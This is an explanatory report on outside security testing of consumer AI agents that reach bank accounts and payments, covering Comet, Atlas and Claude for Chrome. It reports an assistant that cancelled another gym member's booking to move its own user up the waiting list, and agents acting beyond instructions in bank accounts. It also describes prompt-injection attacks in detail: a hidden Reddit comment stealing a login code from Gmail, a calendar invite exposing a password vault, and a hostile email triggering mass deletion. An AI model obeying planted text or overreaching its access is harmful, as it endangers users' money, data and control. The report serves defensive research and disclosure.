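# Independent security testing of consumer AI agents that can reach bank accounts and payments

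## Why outside testing is asked for before an agent gets access to money

A consumer AI agent is a product for the general public in which a language model carries out tasks using tools, a browser or connected accounts. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. During 2025, Amazon, Google, Perplexity and others announced agents that shop and pay. In May 2026, customers in the United States became able to link ChatGPT to their bank records and to give an agent its own credit card.

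In independent security testing, people who do not work for an agent's maker attack the agent as a criminal would and report what they find. They do this with the owner's permission or on their own copy or account. Attacking a system to test it is called red-teaming. Outsiders have long tested software companies' products this way. The newer idea is that nobody should trust an agent with anything valuable until outsiders have attacked it and the maker has fixed the problems they found.

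OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, has an "agent mode" in which ChatGPT clicks and types on the user's behalf. On the day of its release, Simon Willison, a British programmer who blogs about language models, wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that he would not trust any such product "until a bunch of security researchers have given them a very thorough beating". He was writing about browser agents in general and his own habits, and did not mention bank accounts. He also wanted a detailed explanation of Atlas's defences, since the main one seemed to be having the user watch the agent at all times.

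According to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025), Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, listed red-teaming exercises, new training methods and other safeguards for ChatGPT Atlas, but conceded that attacks through text that the agent reads remain largely an "unsolved security problem". Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, credited the company's effort but remained sceptical. Axios found other security experts who also thought it too early to trust any AI browser.

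### How an agent reaches money

How much harm an agent can do depends largely on how the user connected it. The narrowest connection is read-only access, which lets the agent see balances and transactions but not move money or change the account. This access usually comes through a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid that connects apps to bank accounts with the customer's permission. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US nonprofit FinRegLab, describes how aggregators at first collected customers' login details and copied the figures off the bank's web pages. Aggregators have since been moving to tokens, which are credentials that release certain data without opening the whole account.

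ChatGPT has let users link financial accounts through Plaid since May 2026. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the model receives balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. It cannot make payments, trade or change settings. OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, now lists free users as eligible too. Any list of transactions contains text that other people wrote, such as payment references. An attacker who hijacked the link could not empty the account, but might still extract a person's financial history or manipulate the advice they get.

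Transactional access is permission to pay, transfer, trade or change account settings. The crudest way to grant it is to give the agent the customer's password. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), relaying an Axios report from October 2026, describes customers who do this although most banks' guidelines require a human to log in. A password can't limit the agent to viewing the account, so the agent can do whatever the customer can unless the bank asks for something further, such as a code from the customer's phone.

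An agent in a browser may not need the customer's password. When a customer logs in, the bank's site leaves a small file, a cookie, in the browser and treats every request that carries it as the customer's own. The agent in Atlas cannot read saved passwords or autofill data, according to the OpenAI help page that Willison quotes, but it does not need them on a site where the user is already logged in. OpenAI also offers a logged-out mode, where the agent starts without those cookies and the user approves each login.

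Agents can also reach money through stored cards. Quick and colleagues list several shopping agents from 2025, including Amazon's "Buy for Me" and a partnership that lets Perplexity's assistant pay from a user's PayPal or Venmo wallet. At the time, all of them appeared to require the customer's consent to each purchase. In May 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood (2026) went further by introducing a virtual card for the agent alone. The card has its own number, and the customer sets its spending limit and decides whether purchases need individual approval.

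Robinhood launched a separate funded account on the same day. The customer opens a trading account for the agent and pays money in, and the agent can trade only with that sum. According to a later Robinhood product page, *Put institutional power to work*, approval of each trade is switched on by default. This design caps trading losses but does not prevent data leaks. The customer also authorises the agent to view account data, which then leaves Robinhood's systems for those of the AI provider. Robinhood states that it does not supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, and that the customer assumes all risk for their orders.

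### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill. The agent opens the supplier's website to find the amount and the account number. In the comment section of the same page, a stranger has asked AI assistants to put the word "marmalade" in the reference of any payment. The agent pays the right company the right amount, with "marmalade" in the reference. No money is lost, but a stranger with no password and no contact with the user has written part of a bank payment, and the same method could be used to change the payee. This attack, in which an agent treats text it reads while working as an instruction, is called indirect prompt injection.

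In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C traces the weakness to how developers build these products. They combine their own instructions and outside content in a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as if there were a firm boundary between the two. In the electricity example, the prompt would contain the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page, including the stranger's line. The model computes a likely continuation of the whole prompt. If that continuation is a command to fill in the reference field, the surrounding software carries it out, and the command doesn't show whose text led to it.

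In SQL injection, an older flaw that looks similar, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a request is command and which is data, so the database can never run the data. Developers can't separate the two this way inside a language model because, as David C explains, there is only ever the next token (a fragment of text). They can lower the odds of a hijack by training the model to favour its user's instructions or by labelling outside text as such. Filters that look for known phrases help less, because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

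He therefore advises designers to assume the model can be confused and to use ordinary code, which the model cannot override, to limit what it can do. He likes a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Under this rule, an agent that had just read a stranger's comment could not pay anybody. This would prevent the marmalade case, but it would also block much of what people want an agent to do, which is to read the open web and then act.

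Prompt injection works on real products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user with a hostile email in their inbox asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

### The argument, premise by premise

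Set out in steps, the case for waiting until outsiders have tested an agent runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent acts with the user's full authority.
2. Transfers can be hard to reverse.
3. The user cannot inspect the product.
4. Its maker has a commercial interest in release, and the maker's testers share its engineers' blind spots.
5. Attackers adapt to the defences they meet.

A shared password gives an agent full authority over an account, and an open browser session gives nearly as much. OpenAI lists sending money among the things that a hijacked Atlas agent could hypothetically do. A read-only link gives no such authority, and Robinhood's separate account gives authority over only one sum. Products that rely on training to limit the agent are harder to judge. Quick and colleagues report that OpenAI trained its 2025 ChatGPT Agent to refuse bank transfers, but injection works by changing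 what the model does, so it could override that refusal. ZwillGen, a law firm that tests agents, argues in *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) that a safety instruction is not an enforceable boundary if the agent can reinterpret or modify it. An agent therefore has whatever authority the controls outside the model leave it, and testing matters most where those controls are weak. Even a capped account needs some testing to check that the cap holds.

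How hard a payment is to undo depends on the payment method. Card payments have dispute procedures. Payments in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency) settle immediately, including across borders, and it is unclear whether the US law on electronic transfers covers them. Even for cards and bank transfers, it is unsettled who bears the loss when an agent makes a wrong payment. Payments are hard to undo often enough to justify testing an agent before it gets access. Read-only access can also cause irreversible harm, because a leaked bank statement cannot be made private again.

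Nobody can check an agent by looking at it. Quick and colleagues note that such a system may consist of dozens or hundreds of interacting programs that learn over time, which makes its behavior hard for customers, banks and regulators to explain. Watching the agent work is of limited help. Chalhoub, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) two days after Atlas appeared, pointed out that an attack on a normal browser requires several actions from the victim, whereas an agent reads and decides on the user's behalf, so the exposure is "really invisible". A maker's published scores may measure something other than security. When OpenAI launched its bank links, it reported that the default model scored 79 out of 100 on an in-house set of finance tasks, which over 50 finance professionals helped to evaluate. That score measures the quality of advice, not resistance to hijacking. Users therefore have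 to trust someone else's assessment, though not necessarily a tester's, since people cannot inspect aircraft or banks either and rely on regulators and liability law as much as on testers.

An agent's maker could vouch for its security, but commercial interests and blind spots may make its word less reliable. The company earns money from releasing the agent, though it also has a strong commercial reason to prevent a public theft through its browser. The evidence for blind spots is stronger. ZwillGen's testers begin by mapping an agent's tools and permissions, and they report that it can often do more than the product team intended. OpenAI had run internal exercises on Atlas. Fortune reported in December 2025 that several outside researchers then showed that a few words hidden in a Google document or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent. Companies may also lack the skill to test their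 systems. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Mother Jones that "very few deployers of AI know how to test that AI well", referring to companies that use AI systems on people's data.

OpenAI's account of its own testing is the best counterexample to the argument for outside testing. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, to train a language model to attack its Atlas agent. The attacker drafts a prompt injection and tries it on a simulation of the agent. It then sees the agent's full reasoning and actions, and uses them to revise the attack over several rounds. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outsiders. The company reports that its attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and has found strategies that did not appear in the human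 red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

If that is right, outsiders are less able to find some flaws, at least those that take privileged access and a lot of computing power to discover. But they are free to publish what they find. OpenAI chose which discovery to show, and readers cannot tell how many others there were. Outsiders also have interests of their own. Brave, which has published attacks on AI browsers, makes a browser itself, and ZwillGen sells assessments. But other people can check a rival's public demonstration by repeating it, and nobody outside OpenAI can do that with OpenAI's attacker. The fourth premise is therefore stronger if it means that outsiders' findings are easier to believe than if it means that outsiders find more flaws.

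Attackers adapt, and Stuckey expects them to spend "significant time and resources" on fooling ChatGPT, so a test that replays a fixed list of old attacks proves little. An adaptive attack, which the tester designs or revises to target a specific defence, is more informative, and any measured success rate depends on which kind the testers used. A passed test goes out of date as attackers find new methods. A failed test also goes out of date when the developer changes the agent. OpenAI had sent every Atlas user a retrained agent by late December 2025, so whatever researchers had shown in October concerned a model that users no longer had.

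OpenAI adds that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". If Willison's condition is read literally, then, testing would never be finished. Users can learn from thorough testing that researchers found certain holes and the maker closed them, but not how many remain. David C draws the harsher conclusion that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. For a bank account, that would mean withholding or capping the agent's access to transactions, whatever the testers report.

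### Losses without an attacker

An agent can also lose money without anyone stealing it. In a warning about agent mode, reproduced in Techdirt's *Are Web Browsers With Integrated Chatbots A Paradigm Shift* (2025), OpenAI states that agents may make mistakes and are susceptible to hidden malicious instructions. Jake Williams, an analyst at the advisory firm IANS, told Scripps News for *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* that a "rogue" agent need not be malicious and may be carrying out its assigned task in a way its developer never anticipated.

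ZwillGen retells a case from Australia in which a gym member asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book beyond the permitted window. For a class that was already full, it tried the cancellation function on another member, which cancelled that member's place and moved its own user up one position on the waiting list. This happened without an attack, because the assistant was pursuing a legitimate goal with more access than anyone had noticed.

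In October 2026, American banks reported that AI agents inside customer accounts sometimes acted independently of their instructions, according to Mother Jones, though one bank official admitted that banks have trouble telling an authorised agent from one that has strayed from its instructions. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* notes that these reports do not establish any financial losses.

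Security testing mainly addresses attacks, so a red team tries to find out whether a determined adversary can make the agent misbehave. Measuring how often the agent misreads ordinary requests requires giving it a great many of them and counting the failures, which is slower, duller work and calls for different skills. The two kinds of testing overlap. In some of ZwillGen's tests, for example, the tester gives the agent a goal, blocks the obvious route and watches whether it asks, stops or works around the obstacle. A spending limit outside the model reduces losses from both attacks and mistakes.

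In September 2026 six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for agents that shop. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks found that consumers feared an agent would buy the wrong thing, spend too much, or lose their money to fraud. PYMNTS's own research found that 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent shop and pay. A clean security report would partly address the fear of fraud, but not the fear of wrong purchases or overspending.

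### Who does the testing

Forms of testing differ in who invites the testers, who sets the rules and who sees the results. An internal red team consists of the maker's own staff, or software such as OpenAI's automated attacker, and the maker decides what to publish. In a commissioned audit, the maker pays an outside firm. According to ZwillGen, the testers usually begin by identifying test accounts, limits on data, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping and a procedure for urgent findings, and at the end they report what a realistic attacker could achieve and which controls failed. The client need not release the report. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a scope that the company publishes. Anything outside that scope earns nothing and may break the rules. A public competition invites many people to attack the same systems for prizes over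 a set period, with agreed criteria for success, so it can measure how often attacks succeed as well as find individual flaws. A regulator or statute may also require a test, usually with conditions on who may carry it out and who must receive the findings.

Uninvited researchers need nobody's permission to begin. They buy or download the product, attack it on their own account and decide what to do with the results. Most follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. They run a legal risk, which some companies reduce with a safe harbour, a promise that good-faith research will not lead to lawsuits, prosecution or account bans. The researchers choose what to test and when, usually after the product's public release, and the maker cannot veto what they publish.

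## Perplexity's Comet browser: researchers who tested without being asked

Perplexity, a US company best known for its AI search engine, released a web browser called Comet in July 2025. Its assistant sits in a side panel, reads the page on screen, and can open other pages, click and type. The user may be logged in to email, shops and a bank in the same browser. Within weeks, outside researchers had attacked the assistant to test its security, without asking Perplexity first.

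### What Brave found

Brave, which makes a rival browser, disclosed the first widely reported flaw. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib explain that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet gave part of the page to its language model without separating it from the user's request. This let anyone who could add text to the page attack Comet through indirect prompt injection.

In their demonstration, the researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user opened the post and clicked Comet's summary button, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. Without further action from the user, it then read the code in Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply could take over the Perplexity account.

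Brave did not touch a bank account. It wrote of "potential access to banking accounts", and Futurism went further, suggesting that the agent could be told to empty a bank or crypto account, which nobody had shown. The demonstration is still relevant to banking because many services email a one-time code to check that the customer is present. If the agent can open the inbox, it can read the code without the customer being there. A code sent to a separate phone would have been harder to steal this way.

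Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Two days later, Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix. Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched, and on 20 August Brave published its findings. Brave later added a note that further tests had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again.

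Perplexity's head of communications gave a different account, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*: "This vulnerability is fixed". The spokesperson added that the company had a robust bounty programme and had worked directly with Brave on the repair. Both accounts could be true if Perplexity had blocked the attack in the video but not closely related ones, which matter just as much to users.

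Brave was developing its own assistant, Leo, to browse and buy for users, and it examined Comet to compare the two. That competing interest could affect which products Brave attacks, how soon it publishes and how alarming its language is. It gives much less reason to doubt that the attack worked, since Brave published a recording and Perplexity changed the product in response. Brave's assurance that Leo would offer the same capabilities with "robust security guardrails" deserves more caution, because Brave was still developing them.

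### The audit Perplexity had already commissioned

Perplexity had paid for outside testing before the launch. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, did the work in April 2025 and described it in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The testers first mapped how data could travel between the user's machine, which holds cookies and browsing history, and Perplexity's servers, where the chat sessions run. They then built five attacks from four techniques, such as posing as a security check or as a message from the user. In each attack, the user asked for a summary of a hostile page and the agent sent the contents of their Gmail to the attacker.

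Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says Trail of Bits' approach helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet in July, Brave's test also began with a request for a summary and ended with access to Gmail. Perplexity may have blocked the particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness, or a later change may have reopened the gap. Outsiders can't tell which, because Trail of Bits doesn't report retesting the repaired browser.

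A single failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is secure. In the audit, the agent was fooled by a fake warning that happened to contain spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who had started with the correct spelling might have reported that Comet resisted this attack.

Trail of Bits published its account of the audit on 20 February 2026, ten months after the work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what makers disclose about their agents, came out the same month and lists no documented third-party testing for Comet. The audit may well have made the browser safer, but people deciding whether to use Comet during those ten months could not consult it.

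### More flaws, and arguments about what counts as one

In October 2025 Brave published another attack on Comet, this one through the feature that let users take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib show that text too faint for a person to notice could still reach the model and redirect it. The same article covers Fellou, a smaller AI browser that could be attacked if a user just asked the agent to visit a hostile page. Brave held back a flaw in a third browser, Opera Neon, at its maker's request.

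This time, Brave published its findings 20 days after reporting them to Perplexity, and Brave's timeline lists no fix. A common deadline for ordinary software is 90 days. People may suspect the motives of a competitor that publishes before a fix, although early publication also helps users of an unsafe browser.

LayerX, a browser security company, also showed that a crafted link could make Comet consult the user's connected email and calendar. The security writer Bruce Schneier discusses this attack in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) reports that hidden text could make Comet display phishing links, which lead to pages that imitate a trusted site to steal logins. After ActiveFence's initial disclosure, Perplexity reassessed the report and raised its classification.

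Makers do not always agree with researchers, or with each other, about whether a behaviour is a flaw. Cato Networks hid instructions in the last part of a web address and reported the trick to three companies. Perplexity and Microsoft changed their browsers, while Google classed it as low severity and "intended behavior", according to a Register report quoted in Belshaw's *You'll not catch me using an 'AI browser' any time soon*. SquareX, a browser security firm, claimed in another report that anyone who broke into Perplexity's website could gain access to the devices of all Comet users. Perplexity calls that report "entirely false" in TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, arguing that the attack needed developer mode switched on and a human, not the assistant, to do the work. An attack that requires the victim's active help is weaker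 evidence of a flaw in the agent than one that follows from a click on "summarise".

The most serious finding for anyone with money online came from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a calendar invitation could make Comet open the user's 1Password password vault and send the contents to an attacker. The attack required the 1Password extension to be installed and the vault to be unlocked. The vault might contain the login for every account the user has, including ones the agent had never visited.

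Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix* dates Zenity's report to Perplexity to 22 October 2025. Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026, but the researchers got round it, and more patches followed in February. 1Password added settings to harden its own product. Zenity (2026) announced the flaws on 3 March, more than four months after reporting them. As with Brave's first finding, the researchers' retest exposed the failed fix.

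Perplexity did add defences. Evoke Security (2025) lists a confirmation prompt before the browser sends an email or places an order, and BrowseSafe, a system for catching injected instructions. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published later, describes Comet as acting autonomously once the user has started it, unlike ChatGPT Agent, which has approval steps. The Index found no safety results for the browser itself, although Perplexity had published research on its defences.

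### Guardio's fake shop

Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, tested whether Comet would fall for tricks that already work on people. Its report, *Scamlexity*, describes three tests.

For the first test, Guardio's researchers used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet, and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, the agent added the watch to the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking the user. In others, it treated the site as suspicious and refused, or handed the checkout to the user. Guardio ran the test "multiple times" but doesn't say how many runs there were or how many ended in a purchase, so the success rate is unknown.

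The test also began with the agent already on the counterfeit site, so it did not measure how often an agent would find such a shop by itself. Guardio did not test the shop on people, and it describes the site inconsistently, as both convincing enough to pass a casual glance and obviously fake.

In another test, the researchers sent an email that claimed to come from an investment manager at the American bank Wells Fargo. It linked to a real phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet marked the email as a task, opened the link and treated the false login page as genuine. It then prompted the user to enter their credentials and helped with the form. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports that the agent itself entered a username and password, but Guardio does not claim this. Guardio's concern is that the user never sees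 the odd sender address and trusts the page because their assistant opened it.

The last test used a fake version of a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell people from programs. Guardio used hidden text to tell the agent that this one was meant for AI systems and that it should click the button. The agent clicked it, and the browser downloaded a file that Guardio had made harmless.

Only the CAPTCHA relied on injected instructions. The shop contained no hidden instructions, and the agent did what its user had asked, but on the wrong website. Perfectly separating the user's words from the page's words would not have prevented that purchase, but a confirmation prompt showing the shop's real address might have. Guardio's later article *AgenticBlabbering* considers how scammers could use what an AI browser reveals about its reasoning to refine a page until the agent accepts it. That would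 be an adaptive attack, and the occasional refusals in the first test are little reason to expect the agent to resist it.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

Researchers at the University of Washington focused more on the design of these browsers than on particular tricks. They started from the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995. It prevents a page from one origin (roughly, a website's address) from reading or changing a page from another, so a hostile site in one tab cannot see the bank account open in the next. The policy still applies when one site embeds another in its own page, as happens with many advertisements.

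An agent that can read everything on the user's screen may carry information from one site to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products for this by hand in January and February 2026. They built simple pages about the animals that an invented person, Alice, likes, with different animals on each page. If a page about cats had a page about horses from another site embedded in it, and the agent answered that Alice liked horses too, it had read the embedded page. They counted a behaviour as present if it occurred once, and tried at least three more times if it did not. The results therefore show what each agent sometimes does, but not how often it does it.

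| Browser | Reads embedded content from another site | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Obeyed the test page's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode | No |
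| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet can read content embedded from another site and act on a page. In these four, the boundary between sites is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. The researchers completed an attack only on Atlas. A page they controlled got the agent to summarise content from another site and enter the summary into a form that went to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with an embedded page stealing content from the page around it. The reverse attack is more realistic because sites with private data usually block other sites from embedding them.

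The other three resisted, but the researchers had used only a plain instruction and hadn't tried to write a clever one. Unlike the others, Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside any page. Both it and Atlas in agent mode could read passwords that appeared on screen as dots.

Memory creates a risk even without an injected command. Comet, Atlas and Gemini stored chats that combined what they had read on different sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that a page imitating a bank could leave a false phone number in those chats. The agent might recognise the page as a fake at the time but still give the user that number weeks later when asked how to reach the bank. They showed that the conditions for this attack exist but did not carry it out.

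The researchers gave every maker more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, and Anthropic did not answer. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete injection attack. That objection has some merit, since the researchers themselves call their injection simplified. But their finding was that agent mode lets data cross between sites, and a better-written injection would not change that. In their paper, they list Perplexity among the makers that had not replied, but according to the University of Washington's announcement, the company declined.

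Microsoft helped fund the work with gifts, but the results show no apparent bias in its favour. Its browser, Edge, was among the safer ones, mainly because its agent could not act on pages, although the study also found that it was the only one to read freely across tabs from different sites. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's advice page for the public is milder, urging caution in general and particularly with Claude for Chrome.

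Michael Bargury, one of Zenity's founders, similarly calls the weakened protections "design choices, not vulnerabilities" in *PleaseFix* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that Zenity later hijacked Atlas through a single comment planted in a thread on X, and also blamed the architecture more than any ordinary bug. If that is right, a maker can patch individual attacks without removing what makes them possible.

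One remedy is to restore the old rule. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a guard that enforces it in an open-source browser. The guard stopped all violations on the researchers' own benchmark, slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%, and did not measurably reduce the agent's usefulness. *SPIDES* (2026) argues that the boundary between sites is the wrong one to enforce, because carrying data between sites is often harmless and what the user wants, while a theft can happen inside one site. In its example, a private message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's hidden recovery email address into their public profile. A bank's website has the same weakness, because a payment reference written by a stranger and the transfer form share an origin, so the same-origin policy would not separate them.

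### What uninvited researchers may do

Brave took over a Perplexity account, Guardio built its own shop, and the Washington team used its own test pages and the lead researcher's accounts. None of these researchers tried to empty a real bank account. Testing this way protects the public and lowers the researchers' legal risk.

Anyone who signs up for an AI product accepts its terms of service, which commonly forbid automated use, reverse engineering and attempts to get around safeguards. Much security testing involves at least one of these. A company can sue a researcher who breaks the terms or close their account.

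The main American criminal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a system that are closed to them, but not when they use permitted access for an improper purpose. Under that reading, a researcher who plants text on their own page and lets their own agent read it has a fairly strong legal position. That position is weaker if the hijacked agent then enters a company's servers or another person's account.

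In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, where the findings serve mainly to make products and their users safer. Showing that an agent leaks its owner's email fits this description well. Testing a chatbot for biased answers fits less well, because it may not count as looking for a security flaw. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and states have their own computer-crime laws.

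In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted disclosure practice. They also asked for protection against account bans, because a company can end a study by locking the researcher out. They suggested that independent bodies vouch for researchers, or that companies offer a proper appeal against bans.

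*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional software bugs, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every maker it might affect. Without such a centre, Cato had to contact its three companies separately, and the Washington team wrote to seven. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) does not name the browsers the company attacked because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, so their users cannot find out that they are affected.

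Some companies now protect researchers through their bounty programmes. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, but it cannot authorise testing of anyone else's systems. A researcher testing whether a hijacked Comet could send money from a real bank account would need permission from the bank as well as Perplexity.

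## Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT: developers that limited financial actions while testing

Perplexity released Comet with an assistant that could shop and read email, then fixed flaws as outsiders found them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and ChatGPT assistants, were more cautious about money. Anthropic kept its browser agent off financial sites when it first gave customers access in August 2025. OpenAI trained its agents to refuse bank transfers and required users to watch them on sensitive sites. Anthropic also published attack success rates (the share of attempted attacks that work) as it widened access, so outsiders can compare the agent's permissions with how well it had resisted attack.

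### The August 2025 pilot

Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, is an add-on for Google's browser. It reads the page on screen, clicks and fills in forms, using whatever accounts the user is logged in to. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers to the company's premium Max plan. Anthropic wanted to fix known weaknesses before releasing the agent more widely.

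Anthropic's own red team had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new defences, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one of them, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the defences on, Claude recognised the message as probable phishing, and the overall attack success rate fell to 11.2%.

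Anthropic ran all these tests in an autonomous mode, where the agent asks the user for approval less often, so the figures don't show how many attacks an attentive user would have stopped. The company also doesn't say how many times it ran each case. It probably ran at least some of them more than once, because no whole number of cases out of 123 comes to 11.2%.

The defences included confirmation prompts before the agent published content, made a purchase or shared personal data. Anthropic also rewrote the agent's standing instructions and began testing classifiers, programs that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. The success rate fell from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as commands hidden in a tab's title or in invisible form fields. Anthropic had designed defences with these attacks in mind, so the result is weak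 evidence of protection against attacks it had not anticipated.

About one attack in nine (11.2%) still worked. Willison called this "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Anthropic's precautions suggest that it also considered the rate too high for banking. It blocked the agent from financial services, adult and pirated-content sites, and advised users to keep it away from other pages with financial, legal or medical information.

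Blocking a category of sites can work even when an attacker has fooled the model, provided that ordinary software enforces the block. David C recommends this kind of limit. But a blocklist covers only the sites that someone has put on it, and Anthropic concedes in its safety advice that it has probably missed some. Attackers can also reach money through sites that aren't financial. Brave's attack on Comet stole a login code from Gmail, and an online shop may hold a saved card. For purchases, the pilot relied on the confirmation prompt.

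### Better scores and harder tests

Anthropic wrote in the pilot announcement that it wanted to bring the percentages "much closer to zero" before making the agent more widely available. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) show that the number of users rose to 10,000 three weeks later, on 16 September. The notes for that month list new features and a newer model, but no new attack success rate. The agent became available to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to everyone on a paid plan on 18 December.

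Anthropic reported a test result with the November expansion. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and adapted as it went. About 1% of the attacks succeeded against a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. Anthropic said its improvements had informed the decision to give more people access, but also that 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune.

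The agent left its trial phase in the second half of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, three of the company's newest models resisted every attack in a test first developed for the pilot, even without extra safeguards. Those safeguards are probes, which scan what the agent reads and warn it about likely injections, and a classifier, which compares each action with the user's original request before the agent carries it out. Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

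| Test | Model and safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 123 cases, August 2025 | Pilot version, before new defences | 23.6% |
| 123 cases, August 2025 | Pilot version, with new defences | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards | About 1% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5, no extra safeguards | 17.6% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
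| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 5, no extra safeguards | 3.8% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 5, with probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Fable 5, with probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

In November 2025, Opus 4.5 let through about 1% of attacks with the best safeguards then available. In a separate test with safeguards from the same month, it let through 16.7% of the red-teamers' attacks. Better attacks may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic had also changed the software around the model and the way it graded results. Still, the 1% figure far understated a user's chance of being hijacked by a skilled attacker in 2025. The zero for Opus 5 could also prove too optimistic under a harder test.

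The improvement between models is better supported, since Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 faced the same kind of attacks. Even without extra safeguards, the attack success rate dropped from 17.6% to 3.8%. These rates count only attacks the model encountered, because an agent sometimes finishes its task without opening the page that contains the hostile text. Anthropic checked the remaining successful attacks by hand and reports that all were in low-severity scenarios. It doesn't describe those scenarios, so readers can't judge whether a bank customer would also consider them low-severity.

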